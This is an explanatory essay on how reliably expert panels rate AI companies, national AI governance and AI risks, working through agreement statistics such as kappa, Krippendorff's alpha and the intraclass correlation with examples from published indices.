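# How reliably large expert panels rate AI risk and AI governance

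## Who rates AI risk, and what it means for raters to agree

Many published numbers about AI risk are based on people's judgment. Specialists grade AI companies on their safety practices, researchers score countries on their AI policies, and experts estimate the probability of catastrophes that have not happened. Newspapers report the grades, and governments cite the rankings. How much weight such a number deserves depends on whether other equally qualified people would have given the same one and whether it is correct.

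When a panel grades companies, each member reads a file of evidence on every firm and gives the firm a grade. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine AI developers. Anthropic came top with a C+ and Mistral came last with an F.

Country indices usually rely on local researchers, who look up their own country's laws and policies and code them against a questionnaire. The Global Center on AI Governance, a think tank, hired 135 local experts, one per country, for the second edition of its Global Index on Responsible AI and ranked Norway first, according to its press release, *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*.

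Other experts estimate harms directly. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause harm of various sizes by 2030. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own.

### Why anyone has to judge

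Counting would be better than judging, but often there is nothing to count, partly because companies don't publish the data. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 AI developers on how much they reveal about their models. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, though both the indicators and the set of companies had changed. Companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting their models from theft, so the Future of Life Institute's reviewers look at how each company assesses cybersecurity risks instead. The institute also cannot check individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

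The gravest harms also have little history to go on, so someone has to estimate their risk before the data arrive. Cybercrime has a record that can partly anchor an estimate, as Saeri and colleagues point out, but AI misalignment and AI-driven concentration of power have no base rate. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), a review of the science involving more than 100 experts, says this leaves governments with an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

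Even full disclosure and a long record would not settle what counts as good practice or harm. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) includes an interview with a developer of AI safety tests who had worked on mental health. The developer had found that clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what harm was within their own field.

Researchers who measure democracy face much the same problem. International IDEA's *GSoD Indices Technical Procedures Guide* (2026) lists expert surveys and coding by analysts among the sources for its 155 indicators.

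### Raters, items and rubrics

A *rater* is whoever assigns the score, grade or probability. This is usually a person, though it can be an AI model. An *item* is the thing that receives it, such as one company on one indicator, one country's policy, or one category of risk. A *rubric* is the set of written rules for what earns each score. A *composite index* is a single score that somebody builds by weighting and adding several indicators. (Not everyone takes that last step. International IDEA publishes data on many attributes of democracy for 174 countries and offers no single index of it.)

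The raters in most of these exercises are distributed, meaning that they work separately, often on different items, and have different backgrounds. How much this matters depends on how many items they rate in common. For *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), two authors independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, so any disagreement between them is easy to see. The experts in the Delphi study had less overlap because they rated only the risks they knew about, and each estimate came from between 34 and 163 people.

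With one local researcher per country, the initial coding may include no country scored by more than one researcher. Suppose two countries both deserve a score of 50, but one researcher habitually marks five points low and the other five points high. The index then puts the countries ten points apart, and readers can't tell from the two scores alone whether the gap reflects a real difference in policy.

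### Agreement and accuracy

*Inter-rater reliability* is how much more often independent raters give the same item the same score than they would by chance. Ignoring chance can make raters look more reliable than they are, especially when near matches count as agreement. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave identical scores 60% of the time and came within one level of each other 96.7% of the time. Two people picking levels at random would match exactly 25% of the time and come within one level of each other 62.5% of the time.

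*Validity* is whether the scores measure what their publisher intends them to measure. Reliability doesn't guarantee it. Wan and colleagues found that companies which prepared their own transparency reports, and engaged more with the scoring team, scored considerably higher. Two careful raters could agree on every point of such an index and still be measuring, in part, how much staff time each company gave to the exercise. (One could reply that making this effort is a piece of transparency in itself. But a reader who takes the score as a measure of what a company hides would go wrong.)

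An invented example distinguishes the two ideas. Three raters score a company from 0 to 10 on how well it tests its models before release. An auditor who could see everything would give it a 6.

| | The panel's average is right | The panel's average is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Raters agree** | 6, 6, 6. All three read good evidence correctly. | 9, 9, 9. All three believed the same flattering document. |
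| **Raters disagree** | 3, 6, 9. A strict rater and a lenient one cancel out. | 5, 9, 10. The raters scatter, and they also lean the same way. |

Agreement statistics show whether a panel's raters agree, but not whether their ratings are correct. Checking that would require knowing the correct rating, which nobody does for AI risk. If the correct rating were 6, three raters who all answered 9 would show the same agreement as three who all answered 6.

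A panel can easily be unanimous and wrong. Its members may all depend on the same company documents, or the organisers may have recruited people who already think alike. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the experts who volunteered for their survey on AI risk may worry more than experts in general, and that each rated the areas they specialise in, where their concern may be highest.

Adding more raters of the same sort does little about it. If each score is off by an amount $b$ that all raters share, plus an independent personal error with standard deviation $\sigma$, then the expected squared error of the average of $n$ raters is

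$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

If raters share an error of 3 points and each also has a personal error of 2, a single rater is typically off by about 3.6 points. The average of a hundred raters is still off by about 3.0, because adding raters reduces the effect of personal errors but does little to reduce the shared one.

The bottom row of the table needs a caveat because it assumes that a right answer exists. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated an AI system's responses on mental health and agreed poorly on every factor. They agreed least on the handling of boundaries and ethical disclaimers, where the reliability of a single rater was 0.087, on a measure that equals 1 when all the variation in scores comes from real differences between the responses. Careless rating would produce scatter without much pattern, but here, when one rater scored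 high, the others systematically scored low. The researchers concluded that the three held different principled views of what an AI system should do in such a conversation. An average of their scores might therefore describe a position that none of them holds.

Developers of safety tests disagree about what to do when raters show low agreement. Some developers in *Between Rigor and Reality* treat it as an obstacle, and the one who worked on mental health ran many training sessions and group discussions to overcome it. Others see it as a feature of the task, because safety means different things to different people.

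Disagreement among raters seems to be error on some items and informative on others. Saeri and colleagues distinguish who is exposed to an AI risk, a largely factual question that better evidence could in principle settle, from who ought to be responsible for it, which depends largely on values. If raters disagree widely about exposure, some of them are mistaken. Wide disagreement about responsibility may itself be the finding, and a training session that removed it would destroy that information.

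### Two meanings of calibration

People who work on ratings use the word "calibration" for two unrelated achievements.

*Scale calibration* means that raters use the points of a scale in the same way, so that a C from one reviewer means the same as a C from another. Raters are usually given anchors, which describe what each point stands for. Anchors are hard to write when one scale has to cover very different harms. In the Delphi study, "catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a civilisation-scale harm such as a lock-in of authoritarian rule. The researchers acknowledge that these may not be equivalent, and that a lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths. The scale also had a gap between "severe" financial loss, which stopped at $10 billion, and "catastrophic" loss, which began at $100 billion, so an expert who expected a $50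 billion loss had no level to choose.

*Probability calibration* means that events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. If a forecaster gives many events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them should occur. A panel can have either kind of calibration without the other. Its experts might agree on what "catastrophic" means but all overestimate how likely a catastrophe is, or they might each have an excellent forecasting record but mean different things by the word.

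For AI risk, the probabilities are much harder to check than the scale. Saeri and colleagues describe their results as a summary of "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Assuming companies and governments carry on as they are, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks an average probability of at least 10% of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If those probabilities are right, we would expect catastrophes in at least 1.8 of those 18 categories on average. Even a count of zero in 2030 would be weak evidence that the experts were wrong, because the categories overlap and the same event could cause catastrophes in several of them or none.

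### From evidence to a published rank

A published rank is the result of several steps, and at nearly every step raters can disagree or all make the same mistake.

Uneven evidence can distort scores before any rater forms an opinion. Five of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index returned its survey, so reviewers had material on those five that they lacked on the other four. Such differences affect all the raters at once, so even a large distortion would not show up as disagreement.

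Next, a rater turns the evidence on each indicator into a score. The two assessors of security controls disagreed mostly about cases where a company's documents described a control but contained no proof that anyone enforced it. If a rubric doesn't specify whether a description is enough, each rater has to decide alone.

Some exercises don't ask for indicator scores. The company reviewers read the evidence for each indicator but assign one grade to a whole domain, such as risk assessment, and each reviewer decides how much every indicator counts. Reviewers who agree on all the facts can therefore give different grades. For example, two reviewers might agree that a company deserves a 4 (an A) on the first of a domain's two indicators and a 1 (a D) on the second. If one reviewer gives the first indicator three quarters of the weight, the domain gets 3.25, about a B. If the other gives it one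 quarter, the domain gets 1.75, about a C−.

In country indices, other people then check the researchers' work. For the first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, a regional hub supervised the researchers in 15 countries and approved or rejected their questionnaires before a further round of review, according to LIRNEasia's *The Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024). These checks catch mistakes, but they also make the supervisor a rater of sorts. A hub that was stricter than hubs in other regions could shift the scores of all 15 countries together.

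The scores then go into an average. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026), in which a panel rated software vendors from 1 to 10 on nine dimensions, gives the arithmetic in full:

$$a_{vd} = \frac{\text{sum of all scores for vendor } v \text{ on dimension } d}{n_v \times m}$$

$$T_v = w_1 a_{v1} + w_2 a_{v2} + \dots + w_9 a_{v9}$$

$n_v$ is the number of raters who scored vendor $v$, and $m$ is the number of test scenarios in which each rater scored it. The first formula gives the panel's average score for one vendor on one dimension. The second multiplies each of the nine averages by a weight and adds the results to get the vendor's total, $T_v$. Every weight is 1 in this study, so the total runs from 9 to 90.

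The subscript on $n_v$ means that the group of raters may differ from one vendor to the next. If it does, a comparison between vendors is partly a comparison between raters. Averaging also hides the spread of scores. The vendor researchers did not keep the individual scores, so they could not compute reliability afterwards. The Future of Life Institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot compute reliability for those grades either.

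Last, somebody sorts the totals into a ranking, where even a small difference in score can separate two places. In the company index, Z.ai came fifth with 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud sixth with 0.87, on a scale with a maximum of 4.3. The overall score is the average of six domain scores, and each domain score is the average of its reviewers' grades. If five reviewers graded a domain and one of them had marked Z.ai a single step lower, say a D− instead of a D, its overall score would have dropped by $0.3 / (5 \times 6) = 0.01$, and the two companies would have tied.

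## How agreement between raters is measured

Suppose two raters grade the same three companies from 0 to 4. One gives them 3, 2 and 1, and the other gives them 2, 1 and 0. The raters put the companies in the same order and the same distance apart, but never give a company the same grade. Their agreement ranges from worse than chance to perfect, depending on the statistical measure.

| Measure | Value for the two graders |
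|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.29 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.55 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.57 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.67 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1.00 |

A published reliability figure therefore means little until the reader knows which measure produced it.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

*Raw agreement* is the share of items on which two raters give the same score:

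$$p_o = \frac{\text{items with matching scores}}{\text{all items}}$$

Some of those matches are luck. Luck produces more of them when the scale has few points, or when both raters use one point most of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater gave each score at their usual rate but without looking at the items. On a yes-or-no scale, if one rater answers yes with frequency $a$ and the other with frequency $b$, then $p_e = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$. Kappa is 1 when the raters always match, 0 when they match as often as expected by chance, and negative when they match less often than that.

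The two graders never match, so $p_o$ is 0. Each awards one 2 and one 1, so grades paired at random would match $\frac{1}{3}\times\frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{3}\times\frac{1}{3} = \frac{2}{9}$ of the time. Kappa is then $(0 - \frac{2}{9})/(1 - \frac{2}{9}) = -0.29$.

Researchers often publish $p_o$ and kappa without $p_e$, but anyone can recover it by rearranging the formula. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, report 85.2% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.67 on 1,000 yes-or-no scores, which gives

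$$p_e = \frac{p_o - \kappa}{1 - \kappa} = \frac{0.852 - 0.67}{1 - 0.67} \approx 0.55$$

So chance alone would have produced matches on about 552 of the 1,000 scores. The raters matched on 852, which is 300 of the 448 additional matches possible, or 0.67. The 55% chance agreement is plausible because two raters who each award the point about 34% of the time would agree that often by chance, and the companies' final scores were close to that rate, averaging 37 out of 100.

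Kappa can be higher when one rater is more lenient than the other, even if they agree no more often. Suppose two raters agree on 60 of 100 yes-or-no items. If each says yes to half the items, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.20. If one says yes to 70 items and the other to 30, chance agreement drops to 42% and kappa rises to 0.31. *Inter-rater reliability of a national acute stroke register* warns of this inflation.

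### Near misses and missing ratings

Kappa counts an A against a B as the same failure as an A against an F. That makes sense for unordered categories, but grades have an order. *Weighted kappa* gives each mismatch a penalty that depends on its size:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, e_{ij}}$$

$o_{ij}$ is the share of items that got score $i$ from one rater and $j$ from the other, $e_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance, and $w_{ij}$ is the penalty. The usual penalty is $(i-j)^2$, so a two-level disagreement gets four times the penalty of a one-level disagreement. The two graders always differ by one level, so their average penalty is 1. Pairing each grade from one with each grade from the other gives the average penalty expected by chance, which is 21/9, or 2.33. Weighted kappa is $1 - 1/2.33 = 0.57$.

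The weights can change the result a lot. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (Young, Gabtraupov and colleagues, 2026), two raters scored AI models that analyse satellite images. When rating the support available to users, they disagreed about two of 14 models, each time by one level. Plain kappa was 0.70, and weighted kappa was 0.89. Both figures are correct, but if a single level decides whether a company passes or fails, the weighted figure overstates the raters' reliability for that purpose.

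Both versions of kappa are for two raters who have scored the same items. Panels are usually larger and patchier. *Krippendorff's alpha* allows any number of raters, ordered or unordered scales, and gaps in the data. It compares disagreement within items to disagreement overall:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

With numerical scores, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the whole pool. (With unordered categories, the difference is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch.) For the two graders, $D_o$ is 1. Their pooled ratings are 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0, which form 15 pairs with an average squared difference of 2.2, so $D_e$ is 2.2 and alpha is $1 - 1/2.2 = 0.55$.

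In *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016) tested how missing ratings affect alpha. When they deleted half the ratings at random in three simulated scenarios, alpha changed by less than 1%. Fleiss' K, a measure related to kappa for larger panels, requires researchers to discard every item with a missing rating, and it was about 25% too low. Real ratings are rarely missing at random, however. If experts skip the AI risks they know least about, those may be the risks on which they would have disagreed most.

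Alpha uses only items with at least two ratings. A country index with one researcher per country therefore has no $D_o$, however many countries it covers.

### The intraclass correlation

For numerical scores the most common measure is the *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between items. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, break each score into four parts:

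$$x_{ij} = \mu + r_i + c_j + v_{ij}$$

$x_{ij}$ is the score that rater $j$ gives item $i$, and $\mu$ is the overall average. $r_i$ is how much better or worse than average the item is, $c_j$ is the rater's severity, meaning a steady tendency to score high or low, and $v_{ij}$ is everything else, such as a misread document. If $\sigma_r^2$, $\sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_v^2$ are the variances of those last three parts, there are two ways to form the ratio:

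$$\text{ICC}_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_c^2 + \sigma_v^2} \qquad \text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_v^2}$$

The only difference is whether severity counts as error.

To estimate these from data, researchers compute three *mean squares*. With $n$ items and $k$ raters, $MS_{items}$ is $k$ times the variance of the items' averages, $MS_{raters}$ is $n$ times the variance of the raters' averages, and $MS_{error}$ measures the variation that neither explains. Then

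$$\text{ICC}_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{MS_{items} - MS_{error}}{MS_{items} + (k-1)MS_{error} + \frac{k}{n}(MS_{raters} - MS_{error})}$$

and the consistency version drops the last term of the denominator. The three companies average 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, which have a variance of 1, so $MS_{items}$ is $2 \times 1 = 2$. The graders average 2 and 1, which have a variance of 0.5, so $MS_{raters}$ is $3 \times 0.5 = 1.5$. Nothing is left over, because the second grader is always exactly one point stricter, and $MS_{error}$ is 0. The agreement ICC is

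$$\frac{2}{2 + \frac{2}{3}\times 1.5} = \frac{2}{3} \approx 0.67$$

and the consistency ICC is $2/2 = 1$.

Whether consistency or absolute agreement matters depends on how people use the scores. If the same panel grades every company and readers care only about the ranking, consistency is enough, because a strict rater lowers every company's score equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. If readers take a D to mean something in itself, or if different raters score different items, a rater's severity affects the result, so absolute agreement is the relevant figure.

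Liljequist and colleagues recommend calculating both the agreement and consistency figures. A consistency figure well above the agreement figure is a sign that some raters are steadily stricter than others. The researchers also describe a formal test based on the ratio $MS_{raters}/MS_{error}$, which should be around 1 if raters are equally strict and around $1 + n(\sigma_c/\sigma_v)^2$ if they differ. If severity varies half as much as the leftover noise, the expected ratio is about 35 for a panel that rates 135 items but only about 3.3 for one that rates nine companies, which is much easier to mistake for luck. So panels that grade a handful of AI companies have trouble detecting their own strict members, at least from a single set of overall grades.

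### What a panel gains by averaging

The ICCs above describe a single rater, but an index usually publishes an average. Averaging $J$ raters divides the variance of their independent errors by $J$, which leads to the *Spearman-Brown formula*. Bartoš and Martinková (2022), in *Assessing quality of selection procedures*, give it as

$$\text{ICC}_J = \frac{J \times \text{ICC}_1}{1 + (J-1) \times \text{ICC}_1}$$

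where $\text{ICC}_1$ is the reliability of one rater and $\text{ICC}_J$ is the reliability of the average.

The psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* had a single-rater ICC of 0.269 across all their ratings. That is low but not unusually so, since Bartoš and Martinková treat values from 0.15 to 0.45 as representative of grant review. At that level, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.525, and the average of seven about 0.72. It takes eleven raters to reach 0.80 and 25 to reach 0.90.

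Bartoš and Martinková show how to convert an ICC into the probability of picking the right items, if quality follows a bell curve. Suppose a panel wants to identify the better half of a large group of companies. Choosing at random would get 50% of the top half right. By this method, a single rater with an ICC of 0.269 gets 67% right, three such raters get 76%, and eleven, whose combined reliability is 0.80, get 85%. So even with a reliability that most researchers would be happy to publish, about one in seven of the companies the panel puts in the top half belongs in the bottom half. This is the best case, because the calculation assumes that the raters are measuring the right thing.

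The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that new raters are as good as the existing ones and that raters' errors are independent. The second assumption is more worrying for ratings of AI companies, because reviewers read the same company documents and may make the same errors. Averaging does not remove a shared error. If the error differs from company to company, it also raises the ICC, because a company that all the raters overrate looks the same in the data as a good one.

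Suppose real differences between companies have a variance of 1 and each rater's personal error has a variance of 2. Flattering or unflattering documents add an error that all raters share, with a variance of 1 and no relation to real quality. The single-rater ICC is then $(1+1)/(1+1+2) = 0.5$, and the ICC for the average of eleven raters is 0.92. But real quality accounts for only 46% of the variation in the panel's averages, and adding more raters could not raise that share above 50%.

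### When the items are nearly all alike

A coefficient can also be low when the raters are doing fine. This happens to kappa when nearly every item gets the same score. Take the 85.2% agreement again and change only how often the raters say yes:

| Each rater says yes to | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of items | 50% | 0.70 |
| 34% of items | 55% | 0.67 |
| 10% of items | 82% | 0.18 |

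The raters agree equally often in all three rows. Kappa is low in the last row because they could have agreed almost as often by answering no to nearly everything.

In the satellite study, one question was whether a model came with benchmark results that others could replicate. The two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models, but kappa was 0.00. This can only happen if one rater gave all 14 models the same answer. The agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is then 13/14, the same as the observed agreement, $p_o$.

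Young and colleagues consider such a kappa misleading and report another coefficient, *Gwet's AC1*, beside it. AC1 has the same form as kappa but calculates chance agreement differently. On a yes-or-no scale it uses $p_e = 2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the share of yes answers from both raters together. When nearly all the answers are yes, $p_e$ is close to 0, and AC1 for the 14 models is 0.92, which Young and colleagues say better reflects true agreement.

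It does if the question is how often the raters match. It doesn't if the question is whether they can tell one item from another. Imagine two raters who never open the files and each mark a random 95% of companies as failing. They will match about 90.5% of the time. Their kappa will be around 0, which seems right, but their AC1 will be around 0.90. A kappa of 0 on 14 nearly identical models doesn't show that the raters were careless, but there is also no evidence in those ratings that they could have spotted an exception. The safest course is to publish the full table of who gave what, or at least the raw agreement beside kappa. (*Automatic Bone Removal in CBCT Scans of the Body Trunk*, in which readers gave almost everything a 1 on a four-point scale, relies mainly on raw agreement because alpha can fall to about 0 on such data.)

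The ICC has a version of the same problem. Its numerator is the variation between items, so the ICC falls when the items hardly differ, even if the raters are just as careful. Suppose each rater's error has a standard deviation of 1 point, and no rater is consistently strict or lenient. If the companies' real scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the ICC is $4/(4+1) = 0.8$. If nearly all the companies are failing and their real scores have a standard deviation of only half a point, the ICC is $0.25/(0.25+1) = 0.2$.

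In grant review, for example, reviewers' scores may be reliable enough across all proposals, but *Enhancing Psychometric Analysis with Interactive SIA Modules* (2024), citing work by Erosheva and colleagues, warns that the reliability estimate will often be zero when researchers look only at proposals of similar quality.

This makes it risky to compare coefficients between indices, or between editions of one index. If weak AI companies improved until they matched the strong ones, the ICC would fall even if the raters were as accurate as before. Publishing the typical error in points would help, since it is 1 point in both examples above. A low ICC among similar companies is still a reason to doubt the ranking. If companies differ by half a point and raters err by a whole point, a single rater's ranking is mostly noise.

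### Verbal labels

Many papers translate their coefficient into a word. Bommasani and colleagues call their kappa of 0.67 "substantial", following a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch published in 1977. Other authors have proposed other scales, and the same number can earn quite different words:

| Coefficient | Landis and Koch (kappa) | McHugh (kappa) | Cicchetti (ICC) | Koo and Li (ICC) |
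|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | fair | minimal | poor | poor |
| 0.45 | moderate | weak | fair | poor |
| 0.67 | substantial | moderate | good | moderate |
| 0.78 | substantial | moderate | excellent | good |

None of these scales is based on a calculation of the consequences of a given level of disagreement. *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment* points out that Landis and Koch called their own cut-offs arbitrary. McHugh's scale is stricter because McHugh had clinical laboratories in mind. According to *Evaluating inter-rater reliability*, McHugh argued that "substantial" is a misleading word for 61% agreement when a 40% error rate would be serious. This argument treats kappa as if it were raw agreement, but the transparency raters had a kappa of 0.67 and disagreed on only 15% of scores. Still, McHugh's broader point seems right that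 how much agreement is enough depends on what happens when the raters are wrong.

Krippendorff advises treating an alpha of 0.80 as good and not drawing conclusions from anything below 0.67. Zapf and colleagues urge caution with all general cut-offs, because the coefficients depend heavily on how common each category is. For example, a kappa of 0.5 may be respectable on an indicator that nearly every company fails but poor on one that half of them pass.

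For the ICC, a label is even less useful unless the type of ICC is also given. The psychiatrists' ratings, for example, are "poor" on Cicchetti's scale for a single rater and "fair" for the average of all three. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* summarises guidelines in which Koo and Li ask researchers to state the statistical model, whether the figure is for one rater or an average, whether it measures agreement or consistency, and its confidence interval.

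### Why a coefficient needs an interval

A coefficient from a sample of items is an estimate, and with few items it can be far off. A rough 95% interval for kappa is

$$\kappa \pm 1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{p_o(1-p_o)/n}}{1-p_e}$$

where $n$ is the number of items. For 85.2% agreement and a kappa of 0.67, the interval with 1,000 items runs from 0.62 to 0.72. With 100 items it runs from 0.51 to 0.83, and with 30 items from 0.39 to 0.95, which on Landis and Koch's scale is anything from "fair" to "almost perfect".

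This uncertainty affects any decision based on the coefficient. The psychiatrists' coefficient of 0.269 has an interval from 0.245 to 0.293. A panel would need 13 raters to reach a reliability of 0.80 at the lower end of that interval, and 10 at the upper end.

Simple formulas like the one above tend to give intervals that are too narrow. Zapf and colleagues simulated 81 combinations of panel size, number of items, number of categories and strength of agreement. In most cases, the standard formula's 95% intervals for Fleiss' K contained the true value less than 95% of the time, and using up to 1,000 items did not fix this. They recommend the *bootstrap* instead. A computer randomly draws a new set of items from the original set, allowing repeats and keeping the set the same size, and recalculates the coefficient. It does this about 1,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the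 interval. These intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time for both Fleiss' K and alpha.

Krippendorff's own bootstrap procedure, which some standard software uses, draws pairs of scores instead of whole items. In simulations with 100 items, its intervals contained the true value only about 60% of the time. In a company index, a thousand scores may come from ten companies on 100 indicators, and two raters who read one company's documents differently may disagree on many of its indicators at once. The scores are therefore not independent, so the interval from 0.62 to 0.72 is probably too narrow. Resampling whole companies would allow for this, but with only ten companies, the resulting interval would itself be unreliable.

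## How far raters of AI companies agree

Only two of five well-known assessments of AI companies have a published rate of agreement between raters. Both used yes-or-no questions, and Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both, so the published rates cover only one group of researchers and one type of scoring. The other three assessments use broader scales.

### Questions about transparency

For each edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, two members of the research team independently decide whether each company earns a point on each of 100 indicators, then discuss their disagreements. Wan and colleagues report that the raters agreed on 85.2% of scores in 2023, 85.3% in 2024 and 89.4% in 2025, when they disagreed on 138 of 1,300. The higher figure for 2025 doesn't by itself show that agreement has improved.

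Raw agreement depends on how many points the companies earn. Suppose two raters always have a kappa of 0.67. They will agree on about 84% of scores when companies earn half the points, but about 92% when companies earn 14% of them, as xAI and Midjourney did in 2025, because more scores match by chance. Raw agreement can therefore rise because an index adds companies that disclose less.

To compare editions, a reader needs the share of points that the raters awarded in their first round. For 2025 it is possible to work this out. Companies averaged 40.69 points in the end, but correspondence with them had added 9.71, so the first scores averaged about 31. Two raters who each award 31% of the points agree by chance about 57% of the time, which gives

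$$\kappa = \frac{0.894 - 0.572}{1 - 0.572} \approx 0.75$$

The exact value lies between 0.72 and 0.77, depending on how the 138 disagreements were distributed. The final average for 2024 was 58, and kappa would have been about 0.70 for any first-round average between 40 and 60. Kappa was 0.67 in 2023. So agreement probably improved, and some of the improvement came in 2024, when the raw rate hardly changed.

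The raters may not be the reason agreement rose, though. For 2025 the team kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged and made several others more specific. For example, a company used to earn a point for any clear description of several of its model's capabilities, even an incomplete one. Now it has to list the capabilities that it specifically trained for in the later stages of development. In 2025 both raters also worked from the same report on each company, whereas in 2023 the researchers searched for public documents themselves, and some disagreements arose because one of them had missed something.

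Giving both raters the same report removes that cause of disagreement, but they can still agree on a wrong score if the report is incomplete. Seven of the 13 companies wrote their own reports in 2025, and the research team compiled the other six. The team also had an AI agent search the same kinds of sources. It found relevant information that people had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, which the team added before scoring.

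Companies then saw their first scores and clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 19 indicators each, while the raters had disagreed on only about 11 per company. Some of the replies contained new disclosures, so the first score wasn't always wrong when the raters gave it. The 89.4% agreement rate measures how consistently two people scored the same set of disclosures, but much of the uncertainty in a company's score was about what that set should include.

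The raters also belong to the team that writes the indicators and have had months to discuss what each one means. Outside raters with only the written rubric would probably agree less often.

### Questions about promises

Agreement was much weaker in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which used the same format. Its two raters scored 16 companies on 30 indicators and gave the same score in 363 of 480 cases (75.6%). All the authors then discussed the other 117.

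The authors call this substantial agreement but don't report kappa. Companies ended up with 53% of the points, so chance agreement was about 50% and kappa about 0.51. If the authors didn't change the scores on which the two raters agreed, kappa must have been between 0.46 and 0.54, no matter which rater scored higher in each disagreement or how it was resolved. Landis and Koch call agreement in that range "moderate".

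The researchers took the wording of each indicator directly from the companies' promises, and they cite the vagueness of that wording as a core source of disagreement. One indicator asks whether a company takes steps to protect children. Meta works with two child-protection organisations, but the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. The researchers decided that a constructive step should earn the point even if the company's other conduct contradicted it. Before that rule was set, two raters could easily have given Meta different scores.

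The two raters worked out such criteria during the scoring, as disagreements came up. They were therefore still developing their rubric when they reached the 75.6%, and they might agree more often if they used the finished version on a new set of companies.

There is also reason to think that 0.51 overstates how far raters agree about individual companies. Suppose an index has two indicators, one that 90% of companies pass and one that 10% pass. Two raters who know these rates but nothing about any company assign passes at random to match them. They will agree 82% of the time, and because half of all their answers are yes, their kappa across the whole index will be 0.64.

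The White House indicators vary in this way. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting their models' capabilities, and none earned the one for helping citizens to understand the technology. To allow for this, chance agreement can be calculated separately for each indicator and then averaged:

$$p_e = 1 - 2\bar{p} + 2(\bar{p}^2 + s^2)$$

Here $\bar{p}$ is the average share of companies that pass an indicator, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that share across indicators. On average, 8.5 of the 16 companies passed an indicator, with a standard deviation of 4.9, so $\bar{p}$ is 0.53 and $s$ is 0.31. Chance agreement rises to about 69%, and kappa falls to about 0.2.

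This figure is rough because it uses the settled scores in place of the two raters' own. If the raters' first scores varied less from one indicator to another than the settled ones, the correct value would be higher. But this kind of kappa is more relevant for ranking companies, which depends on telling them apart on the same question. The Transparency Index has the same problem to some degree. In 2023, no company scored a point on 18 of its 100 indicators, and raters could have agreed on many of those without much skill. Publishing both raters' original scores would let anyone do the calculation properly.

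### Letter grades for whole domains

The Future of Life Institute asks for much broader judgments. Each reviewer gives a company one letter grade for a whole domain and decides how to weight the indicators. For the Summer 2026 index, the institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators from public documents and a 35-question company survey. They sorted it into six grading sheets, one for each domain, which described absolute standards for the grades. Each of the seven reviewers graded only the domains that matched their expertise, and could add a short justification to a grade. The institute published the average grades and some of the reviewers' comments, but not the individual grades.

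The averages don't show how far the reviewers agreed, because very different sets of grades can have the same average. If four reviewers grade a domain, an average of C could come from four Cs or from two As and two Fs. Even an average of F could include a B−, since a B− and three Fs average 0.675, below the 0.7 needed for a D−. Six of the nine companies got an F for existential safety, and it is possible, though unlikely, that each of them got a fairly good grade from one reviewer.

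The comments show that reviewers sometimes differed. In the governance domain, some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Others pointed out that these companies had no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers. A reviewer who treats missing evidence as failure will give a lower grade than one who treats it as neutral, but the comments don't show how much the grades differed.

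Reviewers may not have applied the same considerations to every company. They explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic, although the institute's own evidence describes OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral as seeking defence partnerships too. Justifications were optional, so reviewers may have considered those partnerships without mentioning them. The individual grades would show whether reviewers differed more about Anthropic than about the others, but not whether they considered the other companies' military work.

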